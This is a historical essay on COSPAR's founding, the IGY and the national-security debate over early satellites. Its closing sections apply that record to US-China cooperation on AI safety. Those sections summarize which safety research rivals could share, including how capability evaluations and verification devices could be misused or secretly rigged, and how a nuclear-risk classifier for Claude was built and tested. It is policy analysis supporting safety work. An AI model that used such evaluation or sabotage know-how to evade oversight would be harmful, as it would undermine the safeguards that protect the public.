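The IGY ended on 31 December 1958, and its committee, CSAGI, dissolved six months later. Scientists in many countries did not want to lose what they had learned about planning satellite research together, and another body had to take over the data rules that Soviet and American delegates had failed to settle. In October 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) created the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), but within six months the Soviet Union threatened to leave it.

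### A one-year trial

ICSU already had committees for the oceans and Antarctica, which took over those parts of the IGY, but it had none for space. Lloyd Berkner, by then ICSU's president, proposed one to its executive board in Washington at the end of September 1958. He wanted scientists to lead research and the United Nations to regulate. American Spacecraft notes that he also chaired the Space Science Board, which the National Academy of Sciences had formed that June to advise the American government.

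The minutes summarized by URSI (1959) show that the board was sharply divided. The British physicist Harrie Massey spoke for the new committee, and four members warned against deciding too quickly. They compromised on a committee that would last one year, and ICSU's General Assembly approved it a few days later. (COSPAR itself gives London as its birthplace, but the new committee only held its first meeting there, on 14 and 15 November.)

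In London the delegates wrote a charter under which COSPAR would promote basic research using rockets and the vehicles they launched, but would "not normally concern itself" with propulsion, rocket construction, guidance or control. The scientists thus adopted nearly the same distinction that both governments had made for their IGY satellites. The delegates thought it desirable to open launching sites to foreign visitors, but decided that this was not a suitable subject for a working group. ICSU's rules also barred its special committees from arbitrating between members, who had to negotiate with each other directly.

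### Nineteen seats

Seven countries that launched satellites or research rockets had permanent seats on COSPAR: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Three more seats rotated among countries that tracked satellites or did other space research, and nine belonged to scientific unions. The Soviet Union held one of the nineteen seats, and all nine unions had chosen representatives from Western Europe or the United States. India, Peru and South Africa received the first rotating seats, but only South Africa accepted. Changing the rules required two thirds of the full committee, or thirteen votes, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked a change that the others wanted.

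COSPAR's president was the Dutch astronomer H. C. van de Hulst, and its vice presidents were Evgenii Fedorov, a Soviet meteorologist, and W. Albert Noyes, an American chemist. If van de Hulst could not serve, the vice presidents would alternate as acting president every three months, starting with Fedorov.

At the second meeting, in The Hague in March 1959, Fedorov demanded that the other Soviet-bloc countries join, and that Ukraine and Byelorussia have their own seats. Both republics already had seats at the United Nations. The Americans replied that he might as well ask for separate seats for Texas and New York. When the committee refused, Fedorov read out what seemed to be a prepared statement that the Soviet Union could not take part.

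Richard Porter, representing the United States, then proposed opening membership to any country interested in space research and doing some of it. The committee adopted his motion, which allowed the Soviet Union's allies to join, and agreed that its executive would include one Soviet and one American vice president. The Soviet Union stayed, and Anatolii Blagonravov, a less combative delegate, represented it at later meetings.

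The settlement was probably more gradual than this suggests. After the meeting, van de Hulst told reporters that there was a general feeling that COSPAR did not represent the world's scientists well enough, and that suggestions for broadening it had gone to ICSU. The membership was still being revised a few months later, when the UN secretary-general described COSPAR in a report reprinted in URSI's *Bulletin n° 118* (1959). The two vice presidents had been in office since November, so that part of the settlement only guaranteed what the Soviet Union already had. The unions could also correct the balance themselves. A list of their representatives published by URSI (1960) shows a Soviet academician in the biologists' seat.

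Western members could give way because COSPAR had no power to bind anyone, so more Soviet-bloc votes could do them little harm. ICSU had also declared in October 1958 that admitting a country's scientists did not mean recognizing its government, so Porter could let in more communist academies without raising a diplomatic question.

### The same quarrel at the United Nations

In November 1958 the United States and nineteen other countries asked the UN General Assembly for a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. The Assembly created it the next month with eighteen members, only three of them from the Soviet bloc. All three boycotted it, and India and the United Arab Republic also stayed away.

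The UN committee met in May and June 1959 without the countries boycotting it. UN officials had worried that it would have little to discuss except American experience. COSPAR offered a partial way around the boycott because the Soviet Academy of Sciences belonged to it. The secretary-general enlisted experts from ICSU and COSPAR to help write a survey of space research for the committee. The committee advised against creating a UN space agency.

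The General Assembly made the committee permanent in 1959, under a resolution listed in ESA's *The 1950s*, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued to disagree. The Soviet Union wanted general principles of space law first, while the United States preferred to reach small agreements one at a time. In 1962 the Reuters report *Little Accord On Space Co-operation* described a nine-point Soviet plan that the United States had rejected in full. Two of the disputed points were a ban on nuclear tests in space and a rule that only governments could own communications satellites. The Soviet Union also found the American suggestions unacceptable.

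Seats on the United Nations committee mattered more than seats on COSPAR because the committee might help decide what was legal in orbit, including whether a satellite could photograph another country. COSPAR's charter left such questions to governments.

### Frequencies, orbits and clean spacecraft

COSPAR's most immediate success was in reserving radio frequencies for space research. In 1957 American trackers had rushed to modify their stations because Sputnik did not use the frequency they had prepared for. At The Hague in 1959, COSPAR drew up a list of frequencies to reserve, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that allots the radio spectrum, considered it in Geneva later that year. COSPAR had asked for at least one channel 15 kilohertz wide between 100 and 300 megahertz. It got the whole band from 136 to 137 megahertz, more than sixty times as wide, with space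 research as a primary user, but not the channel near 5 megahertz that it wanted for studying the ionosphere.

COSPAR held its first symposium in Nice in January 1960. In an account that URSI printed, the British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the Americans planned to launch ten scientific satellites, two space probes and 132 high-altitude rockets that year. The Soviet delegate described a program that included mapping the stars at different wavelengths and sending craft to Mars and Venus, but he gave no dates.

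The delegates in Nice also adapted an IGY network that had sent telegrams around the world to warn observatories of solar flares. Renamed SPACEWARN, it would now distribute satellites' orbits. The IGY's rules had called for an announcement within 24 hours of a successful satellite launch, stating when and where the satellite reached orbital speed and the weight of every object in orbit. A COSPAR committee drew up recommendations for reporting launches, predicted orbits and precise orbits. COSPAR's finance committee advised the World Data Centers to keep processed readings, because copying all the raw ones was impractical. In 1961 COSPAR published a reference atmosphere, a set of standard values for air density, pressure and temperature at each height. Researchers in different countries could use it to compare their measurements or estimate the drag on a satellite.

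COSPAR also addressed the concern that spacecraft might carry microbes to other planets and ruin the search for life there. In February 1958 the American academy had urged scientists to plan such flights with great care, and Berkner had taken its resolution to ICSU, which formed a committee to write a code of conduct. Nobody could make a spacecraft perfectly sterile, so COSPAR had to choose an acceptable risk. In 1969 it reaffirmed a limit of one chance in a thousand of contaminating Mars and other planets over a twenty-year period of exploration. It expected about a hundred flights in that time, so each could have about one chance in 100,000 if the risk was divided equally.

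The limit would protect a planet only if every launching country kept to it. At COSPAR meetings, the United States described in detail how it sterilized spacecraft. The Soviet Union would say only that it decontaminated its own, and scientists elsewhere had to take this on trust.

### A launch without the rocket

At The Hague, Porter had also offered other countries the chance to send experiments into orbit. In his letter, reprinted as *Formal offer of international co-operation by the USA through COSPAR* (2012), he called this "a truly historic opportunity" for the new committee. NASA would launch single experiments or a complete payload of 100 to 300 pounds that COSPAR recommended. Foreign scientists could come to an American laboratory to build their instruments and fit them to the satellite, but they would not learn how to build the launch vehicle.

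Governments mostly went directly to NASA rather than through COSPAR. The agency launched Ariel 1 for Britain in April 1962 and Alouette 1 for Canada that September, under agreements in which each side paid its own costs. NASA turned down proposals from NATO's staff because working through a military alliance would have undone the effort to make the program look civilian. COSPAR only provided a place to discuss such projects. The *Charter of COSPAR* (1986), a later version of its rules, barred it from recommending that one nation give specific assistance to another.

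COSPAR also left launching sites to others. In 1962 a UN subcommittee proposed that the United Nations sponsor sounding-rocket ranges open to all member states. The first was India's range at Thumba, on the magnetic equator.

### Copper needles

West Ford was an American military experiment in radio communication. The Air Force wanted to put a belt of several hundred million copper needles into orbit and bounce signals off it. Nuclear explosions could disrupt the ionosphere, as the Teak test had shown in 1958, but they would not stop the needles from reflecting radio waves. A thin wire reflects best when it is about half a wavelength long, so the needles, at about 1.8 centimeters, suited a wavelength of 3.6 centimeters, or a frequency of roughly 8,000 megahertz.

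Astronomers feared that the belt would brighten the sky and scatter radio interference into their telescopes. In 1961 ICSU asked COSPAR to examine proposed experiments that might harm other research and to report its findings to scientists and governments. COSPAR still had no group to do this work when the first attempt to spread the needles failed that October. In 1962 it set up the Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments under the Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai. Van de Hulst thought the task important enough to join the group himself, alongside Soviet, American and neutral members.

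A second launch in May 1963 succeeded in forming the belt. Eleven days later, at a UN subcommittee meeting in Geneva, Blagonravov accused the United States of fostering war and ignoring the welfare of world science. The next day he submitted a paper urging the United Nations to have COSPAR study such experiments. COSPAR already had a group to study them, and its Soviet members had missed the first two meetings. Calculations had also shown that the needles would not harm radio astronomy, and the Soviet Union did not dispute the results.

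Blagonravov had a stronger case on nuclear tests, which he raised in the same debate. Homer Newell of NASA considered this cynical, since Soviet tests had put far more radiation into the lower atmosphere than American ones. But fallout near the ground was a different problem from Starfish Prime, whose electrons had damaged satellites in orbit. COSPAR had appointed a committee on contamination by atomic explosions as early as 1959, and Sarabhai's group studied the effects of such explosions on the radiation belts, but neither body could stop a test. In the test-ban treaty of August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to end nuclear explosions in space.

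Scientists still had more influence over West Ford than over Argus. The United States announced West Ford in advance, which gave astronomers time to object and to calculate what the needles would do. COSPAR could examine an experiment only if a government disclosed it, and its members could not force a government to do so.

### Whether the narrow charter saved it

An abstract for a 2018 history, *COSPAR, a young 60-year old space research organisation*, emphasizes that scientists could meet at COSPAR outside the United Nations. Soviet scientists did belong to COSPAR while their government was boycotting the UN committee. The abstract's emphasis is more convincing than COSPAR's description of its early self as an "open bridge between East and West" that ignored political considerations, since the quarrel at The Hague and the bargain that ended it were entirely political.

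The narrow charter helped because neither government had to reveal a missile or a spy satellite in order to belong, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The charter already excluded rockets and guidance when Fedorov threatened to withdraw, and a change in membership kept the Soviet Union in. Small countries also had their own reasons to join, including the American launch offer. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, treats cooperation as one of the foundations of the space race, which suggests that COSPAR also benefited from an existing wish to work together. In November 1960 Porter, James Van Allen and other American scientists met to discuss how COSPAR might better serve space science, according to minutes of the Space Science Board's *Meeting on COSPAR's Future Program* (1960).

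COSPAR never obtained the openness that American scientists had hoped for. A year and a half after its first meeting, Van Allen sent Sedov a telegram, which Walsh found, asking for a telemetry code. In 1963 Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programs, compiled a list of Soviet failings for his colleagues. The Soviet Union had not supplied promised information about its sounding rockets, and it gave no specifics about its Kosmos satellites or its radio tracking stations. Frutkin's list was an internal complaint by one side, and the Pentagon had itself classified all its military launches in 1962. In 1965 Frutkin saw modest progress.

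A wider charter would probably not have changed this, because the two governments did little better when they negotiated directly. After John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev exchanged letters in early 1962, Hugh Dryden of NASA and Blagonravov began talks on joint projects. *The Partnership*, a history of the later Apollo-Soyuz flight, records that they considered meeting again during COSPAR's sessions in Washington that spring. In Geneva in June, they agreed, among other things, that each country would launch a satellite to measure the Earth's magnetic field and exchange the readings. The field varies from place to place, so American scientists needed to know where the Soviet satellite had been when it took each reading. The Soviet Union refused to tell them, apparently because the positions would have shown how well it could track a satellite.

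## How far national security shaped the Year: the historians' debate

Historians agree that the first satellites depended on weapons work and that officials in both countries had secret uses for them in mind. They disagree about how much those uses explain, partly because they are answering different questions. One historian may ask why the White House approved a satellite in 1955, and another may ask why scientists had proposed the IGY five years earlier. The American government also released its papers slowly, so historians writing in 1985 and in 2005 had different evidence.

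### The deleted lines

In an older account that still circulates, scientists wanted a satellite and persuaded the government to pay for it. In *Shaping the Space Age*, an article written for a NASA magazine about fifty years after Sputnik, Kohut writes that the National Academy and the National Science Foundation "made the case in Washington" and then goes straight to the White House announcement. The article mentions neither NSC 5520 nor overflight.

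Walter McDougall had challenged this account in 1985, arguing that the administration secretly aimed to establish a right of overflight for later reconnaissance satellites. Government reviewers had cut the words about intelligence from the copy of NSC 5520 he used. McDougall and Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower's biographer, both correctly guessed what the missing words were about.

Overflight was only part of McDougall's argument in *The Heavens and the Earth*. His main concern was "technocracy", meaning a state that pays for and directs new technology for its own purposes. He thought the Soviet Union had always aimed at this and that Sputnik pushed the United States in the same direction. In his view, even open, civilian science served the Cold War, because a reputation for technical progress counted as much as weapons did. "The space program was a paramilitary operation in the Cold War," he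 wrote, whoever ran it. Evidence that officials cared about prestige as well as overflight therefore does little to weaken his larger thesis.

Cargill Hall, later the historian of the National Reconnaissance Office, extended the argument in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*. He called the IGY satellite a "stalking horse" for reconnaissance satellites and traced the idea to the report of James Killian's panel on surprise attack. Hall also connected the panel's report with freedom of space, although Dwayne Day, writing in The Space Review, says he did not. The version of the essay that Hall completed by 1992 already gives the page numbers in the report, but most readers could not check them because the Eisenhower Library did not release the panel's intelligence section until the late 1990s. Hall also lacked permission to quote the deleted words of NSC 5520.

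Day did the most to fill these gaps. During the 1990s he collected papers from other researchers, Freedom of Information Act requests and newly opened State Department files. They included an uncensored copy of NSC 5520 and documents that quoted the panel's still-secret intelligence section. At his request, the library then released that section, except for a small part about collecting intelligence in the Arctic. Historians now had documentary evidence of an aim that had previously been an informed guess about some missing words. Day recalls that he and other space historians then stopped looking for papers from the period.

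In 2002 the CIA released Richard Bissell's memos of September 1954, which Day found by chance. They moved the government's first known interest in an IGY satellite back by four and a half months. Paul Kecskemeti of RAND had raised the legal idea even earlier, in October 1950, when he suggested first launching an "experimental" satellite into an orbit over the equator. Invention & Technology explains that it would be small and carry no camera, to reduce the risk that the Soviet Union would act against it. Day does not show that Bissell had read Kecskemeti, but a later RAND study of reconnaissance satellites was circulating among senior intelligence officials in 1954.

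These releases leave little doubt that officials wanted the scientific satellite to prepare the way for spy satellites, but they do not show how officials ranked that aim against their other aims. Kenneth Osgood, a historian of Eisenhower's propaganda, gives more weight to prestige and persuasion. He too can cite NSC 5520, which covers both at length.

### Berkner's two careers

Lloyd Berkner, who suggested the IGY, is the strongest link between its origins and national security. He had gone to the Antarctic with Richard Byrd's expedition in 1928 and worked on naval radar during the war. In 1946 he became executive secretary of the board that coordinated research for the American armed services, soon renamed the Research and Development Board. He also advised the State Department on top-secret psychological warfare. In 1950, the year of the dinner at the Van Allens', he published a report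 for the department on the flow of scientific information between countries.

Allan Needell described this side of Berkner's life in a biography published in 2000, much of it based on recently declassified papers. According to Korsmo, the book led more than one IGY participant to admit they had had no idea what Berkner was doing. But Berkner was more than a government agent among scientists. He wanted governments to rely on scientists rather than the other way around, and he thought science could help with the world's problems. He also favored using international meetings to find out what scientists in the Soviet bloc knew.

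Korsmo found that the Research and Development Board's panels and working groups had looked into every IGY topic five to ten years earlier. In late 1950, for example, its panel on antennas reported that too few stations were observing the ionosphere and recommended a chain of them near 75 degrees west, from Canada down the west coast of South America. Two years later the IGY's planners had added two more chains, one through Europe and one through the Far East. Many of the board's advisers later served on IGY committees.

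The overlap is well documented, but it is weaker evidence of military direction than it looks. The board had hundreds of panels, covering medicine and biology as well as the physical sciences, so almost any geophysics program would have matched something they had discussed. The number of ionosphere experts was also limited, so the same people were likely to sit on both kinds of committee.

Korsmo describes the IGY as the result of many small decisions by many groups rather than one office's plan. Scientists, not generals, chose its dates and widened it beyond the poles. Rip Bulkeley, who has written on the Soviet side of the IGY, and Tom Walsh, who used Van Allen's papers, also stress its scientific purpose and scientists' independent efforts. Berkner's military work shaped his knowledge and contacts, but it is much less certain that it gave him the idea for the IGY.

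### Why governments paid

National security explains more about the Year's funding. The geographer Paul Siple told an Army colleague that the Arctic offered "a straight line of attack" on the Soviet Union and that the United States should study the polar regions for that reason if for no other. The Navy expected the decisive battles of a future war to take place where Soviet ships entered the Atlantic, so it needed to know how to operate in sea ice. The services also wanted radio links that would keep working during magnetic storms, which required observations at high latitudes. They paid for the 1950 conference at Caltech, the first place Berkner and Chapman took their idea after the dinner.

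Goossen (2020), in *A benchmark for the environment*, makes the broadest recent claim of this kind. He argues that American strategists needed to understand the whole planet for submarine and missile warfare, and could not do so without researchers in other countries. Scientists then promoted worldwide earth science as peaceful and nonpolitical despite its military uses. The Ohio geodesists, with their reworded Air Force contract, fit this description well. His argument explains less about why 66 other countries took part, since most of them had no missiles.

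Some of those countries had other political reasons, which involved national interests but had little to do with nuclear war. Argentina, Chile and Britain all claimed the same Antarctic peninsula. The US Navy had planned an expedition for 1949 to "explore, occupy, and develop" the continent, and although the Navy canceled it, the Soviet press responded by celebrating a Russian voyage of 1819–21. Governments agreed to set their claims aside during the IGY, but a scientific station still gave a country a presence in Antarctica.

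*The Dynamics of Prestige Races* argues that scholars have confused competition for security, which requires a weapon that works, with competition for prestige, which requires others to see a state succeed. Its example is American space policy from 1957 to 1962, part of a contest that came to absorb more than 4 percent of the federal budget. The argument therefore fits the response to Sputnik better than the decision of 1955, when officials expected to spend about $20 million.

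In the Soviet Union, the missile took priority over the satellite. Korsmo writes that Khrushchev agreed to the satellite only after hearing that it would not take attention or resources from the R-7 missile. Soviet leaders had already paid for the rocket, the most expensive part, for military reasons, so a little scientific or propaganda value was enough to justify adding a satellite.

### Why the United States added a satellite

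In 1948 a group of civilian scientists under Walter MacNair of Bell Laboratories reviewed the Navy's and Air Force's satellite studies for the Pentagon. Hall reports that they considered a satellite clearly feasible but found that neither service had shown a military or scientific use worth the cost. Eisenhower approved a satellite seven years later. By then the IGY had given scientists a definite use for it, the hydrogen bomb had made information about Soviet forces more valuable, and a Soviet satellite had become a real possibility. Any of these changes might have decided the matter, but the available papers don't show that any one would have been enough alone.

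The scientists' initiative is well documented. On 18 May 1955, eight days before the National Security Council endorsed NSC 5520, the USNC (the American IGY committee) approved its satellite program and budget, with one member abstaining. But the committee needed the government to supply the rocket, and the government had several reasons for doing so that the committee did not know about.

In the spring of 1955 the CIA's Bissell was assigned to monitor the satellite policy, and when Vanguard ran over budget he had the agency contribute several million dollars. Frederick Durant, a former CIA space analyst, told Day that Bissell was probably gaining a say in the program. Day later concluded, in the second part of his article in The Space Review, that Bissell was supporting a project he had started himself. Either is possible, and both imply that the agency thought the satellite was worth some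 of its own money.

Other evidence suggests that the legal aim was not urgent. In July 1957 Donald Quarles, the official most committed to the overflight precedent, limited spending on the Air Force's reconnaissance satellite so sharply that it remained a study. The scientific satellite was supposed to clear the way for this one. Hall attributes the limit to officials' belief that the military satellite was still a long way off.

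Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, objects to historians who treat the president's space policy as a passive response to Sputnik. He argues that Eisenhower deliberately pursued reconnaissance and a nonmilitary IGY program side by side. The dates support his objection, since the policy was more than two years old when Sputnik flew. It is harder to prove that Eisenhower planned the two programs as a pair. According to an early official history of military space work, which the NRO approved for release in June 2025, neither satellite program had much money until 1956. The two underfunded programs could have run in parallel without anyone planning it.

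Officials also disagreed about what the scientific satellite was for, so the administration had no single motive. Day found papers in which senior officials argued that a satellite with a clear scientific purpose was more important than the stunt of launching first. By 1957, Eisenhower cared more about reaching orbit than about the instruments.

Some of them may also have believed what they said about peace. *The Province of All Mankind*, a recent history of American space diplomacy, describes people who saw Sputnik as a chance to end the Cold War. One was John McConnell, a North Carolina newspaper editor who wanted the United States to launch a flashing "Star of Hope" satellite and wrote to more than 5,500 newspapers about it. Almost no one in the White House supported the idea. The book does find that many officials sincerely wanted to keep weapons out of space, but they also had practical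 reasons. Space weapons looked expensive and ineffective, and a peaceful program would bring the United States more prestige. Most of this evidence comes from after Sputnik, so it is more relevant to the founding of NASA than to the decision to launch a satellite for the IGY.

### Did Eisenhower let the Soviet Union go first?

Michael Neufeld's study of the Stewart Committee's papers has largely refuted McDougall's idea that overflight decided the choice of rocket. McDougall's other speculation, which has lasted longer in the press, was that Eisenhower's officials would have preferred to launch first but did not think it worth every possible effort to stop the Soviets from doing so, since a Soviet launch would set the same precedent for overflight.

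Journalists have since turned this into a stronger claim. The Independent's *How America's golfing president fooled them all* repeated a BBC report, based on newly declassified papers, that the United States had deliberately let the Soviet Union launch the first satellite. The article said the story "seems solidly sourced" and took it as proof of Eisenhower's cunning.

In *No, we didn't let USSR launch first*, Bille (2018) rejects the theory that the United States let the Soviet Union launch first. For a 2004 book, he and Erika Maurer asked every surviving Vanguard official about it, as well as members of the Army's team, including an aide to General John Medaris. Bille concluded that the theory did not fit the known events. He argues that the Pentagon stopped the Army from putting a satellite on its Jupiter C test rocket because Vanguard was the official project and nobody wanted to upstage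 it. Day's papers also support this conclusion. Defense officials told Wernher von Braun in 1956 and 1957 that they had chosen Vanguard carefully and would keep to their decision.

Interviews cannot settle what the White House was willing to risk. Bille also asked Army historians for the original order to Medaris, but they could not find it. He thinks it may have come by telephone or courier. Air Force historians, who had no reason to protect the Pentagon's choice of a Navy rocket, described the period as a series of mistakes. *An Air Force History* has headings such as "Lost Opportunities" and "The Unnecessary Delay".

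A weaker version of McDougall's suggestion is hard to deny, namely that officials knew the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first and accepted the risk. On 5 July 1957 Allen Dulles wrote to Quarles that the Soviet Union was probably capable of launching one that year, and the administration still did not give Vanguard a higher priority or let the Army prepare a backup. But cost and the priority of missiles explain this well enough. Quarles's remark that the Soviets had done the United States a legal favor dates from four days after Sputnik's launch, and historians have found no earlier paper in which an official gives that favor as a reason to go slowly.

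### What military money did to the science

Historians of the earth sciences ask how military sponsors influenced which questions scientists had the money to study, an issue the argument over NSC 5520 hardly touches. Ronald Doel wrote in 2003 about the military's influence on the environmental sciences in the United States. In the same year, Naomi Oreskes traced the discovery of hot springs on the sea floor to a research program that the Navy had supported for its own purposes. Jacob Hamblin's *Arming Mother Nature* (2013) connects modern fears of environmental catastrophe with military planning. These historians do not generally accuse scientists of faking results.

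The IGY offers some support for this. Scientists in the first polar year of 1882–83 had studied plants, animals and the peoples of the Arctic along with the weather and the Earth's magnetism. The IGY covered only the physical sciences, and its first invitations gave the main subject as the upper atmosphere, which the armed services badly wanted to understand. The international unions for radio science, astronomy and geodesy could also explain this focus, since the proposal had come up through them and their members would naturally suggest their own fields. To show that military money made the difference, a historian would need to find biologists or others whom the organizers turned away, or a country where the services paid for little and the program looked different.

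Rivalry sometimes produced more research. When Soviet scientists presented their IGY plans at Brussels in 1955, their program for ice and frozen ground was so broad that the Americans expanded their own work in the Arctic and Antarctic. The IGY also made some secret knowledge public. Many geophysical measurements were still classified when the organizers began their work, and Korsmo calls the organizers' insistence on free access to data a partial demilitarization of science.

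Goossen adds that sponsors could not control how people used the results. The IGY's measurements of fallout and carbon dioxide helped people see that human activity could alter the whole planet, and he argues that environmentalists took up ideas that had begun in Western security establishments. A military sponsor may therefore have helped get the air measured without determining how people interpreted the readings.

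The greatest documented harm to science came from secrecy. Argus is the clearest case. The measurements were sound, but foreign observers missed an event they could have prepared for. In a 2012 article, Lisa Mundey calls the later presentation of the tests as a scientific experiment "civilianization".

### What closed files could still change

McDougall had to write about Sputnik without Soviet records. He explained that "we have no documents" showing how the engineers had progressed, and this gap led to errors in his book. He dates the R-7's first successful flight to 3 August 1957, eighteen days too early. He also writes that the Kremlin announced a satellite program on 30 July 1955, when Soviet leaders had not yet approved one. The decrees and letters that Russian archives later released corrected such errors and showed how close the simple satellite came to being canceled or delayed.

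The American government is still releasing files, though not steadily. The CIA exempts many of its operational records, and in 2006 researchers discovered that intelligence agencies had been secretly withdrawing documents that were already public. New papers are unlikely to overturn the finding that officials wanted a precedent for overflight, because several independent documents now support it. They could well change historians' account of where the idea came from, as Bissell's memos did. For instance, a record of a conversation between Berkner and the CIA before the Rome meeting would make the scientists' proposal look much less independent.

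The released Soviet papers deal mostly with engineering, launch dates and publicity. Records of legal advice would be more revealing, because they could show whether anyone warned the Presidium in September 1957 that sending Sputnik over the United States would weaken the Soviet case against American spy satellites.

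## What the record implies for joint research on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Both countries are also competing to build the most capable AI models, which have military as well as scientific uses. The organizers of the IGY faced a similar problem when they had to decide what rival countries could share about satellites, which depended on secret weapons work.

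Writers on AI seem to have made little or no use of the IGY as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the models scholars have proposed for international AI bodies, including the UN's civil aviation agency, its climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* suggests the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped to found in 1972 while American forces were fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. Any lesson for AI from the IGY must therefore be largely inferred from the history.

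### What governments and scientists already share

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). That November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a new round of talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

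The United States and China announced the dialogue and the incident channel after another summit, in Washington that September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. The two passages are otherwise nearly the same, and neither defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as "light on details".

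In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced computer chips that week.

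The IGY's delegates also agreed on general principles fairly easily, then spent more than a year failing to settle which recordings each country had to give the others. The American and Chinese governments have not yet publicly begun negotiating such specific obligations for joint AI research.

American and Chinese scientists have their own contacts. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign coauthors for American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign coauthor. China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, where Chinese scholars and researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American group, compared the two countries' rules for advanced models.

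Larger projects have mostly pooled knowledge that was already public. In 2023 Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching an international scientific report on AI safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and both the United States and China took part in the interim edition. The second full report came out in February 2026. In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, listed problems for joint study, such as how to assess a model's risks and how to keep control of it after release. Surveys of published research and lists of open questions reveal very little, which helps explain why rivals could agree on both.

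Testing an unreleased model requires more trust, and governments have so far done it with friendly countries. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. An international network of such institutes has also run a trial using British and Singaporean software, but China was not a founding member of the network.

### Which research rivals could share

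Bucknall and his 21 coauthors asked which kinds of AI safety research would be least risky for rivals to share. They relied on argument rather than an experiment or survey. They took four fields in which people had already proposed or begun cooperation and considered four dangers in each: joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner a chance to sabotage it. They concluded that verification and shared protocols would be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations.

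Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing a company used to train a model. Because the claim is known in advance, checking it need not teach a rival anything new about building models. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, a later version of Eisenhower's offer to Khrushchev. The treaty allowed observation flights only with cameras of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data center might still learn about its security systems, and a partner who helps design a verification device might build in a hidden way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such devices openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

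Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about whom to tell when one happens. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. The main risk is that a country will push for standards that favor its own companies.

Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. Researchers could use a jointly owned computing center to study safety or to train a harmful model. Software that makes safety experiments easier may speed up other AI research too.

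Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. To find a model's upper limit, testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of it, and developers can use the same techniques to improve a product. For instance, the instruction to "think step by step" raised models' scores on many tasks. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use a good test of a dangerous skill to measure their progress. To test whether a model could attack a power grid, testers might have to describe the grid's weaknesses. Joint tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements seem much less risky.

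The paper's authors all listed Western affiliations, and Chinese researchers might weigh the dangers differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of each field for later work, so a safe subject may not be the most useful one. Still, its ranking resembles what happened in the IGY, whose delegates readily agreed to share orbits, argued about telemetry and withheld most details of their rockets. On the current American and Chinese agenda, the incident channel is a protocol, while the exchange on testing models could extend into the more sensitive parts of evaluation.

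### A public tool built with classified knowledge

The American company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, have found one way to use secret knowledge in a public product. They wanted to detect when someone asked Anthropic's Claude models for help with a nuclear weapon. The NNSA knew which questions were worrying but could not reveal all its reasons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

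Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they did it. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure setting. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level they could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and potentially harmful ones. To test it, the company wrote hundreds of artificial conversations based on examples from the NNSA, and the agency checked whether the classifier labeled them correctly. Neither side had to show the other its real secrets. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the company announced the tool on 21 August 2025.

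In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test conversations were harmful, whereas questions about nuclear weapons are rare in actual use. If Anthropic had used 300 conversations, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of those 80, but in actual use it would raise 30,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. Once in use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

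The project resembles the 1960 agreement that let NASA publish conclusions about the Earth's shape while the Pentagon kept the orbital data secret. In both cases outsiders got a useful result they could not fully check. Anthropic could accept this because it trusted the NNSA's judgment about nuclear weapons. A Chinese company would have less reason to trust an American list of warning signs, which might be incomplete or misleading. The NNSA also might not want to give a rival the list, since it shows which questions American weapons experts consider important.

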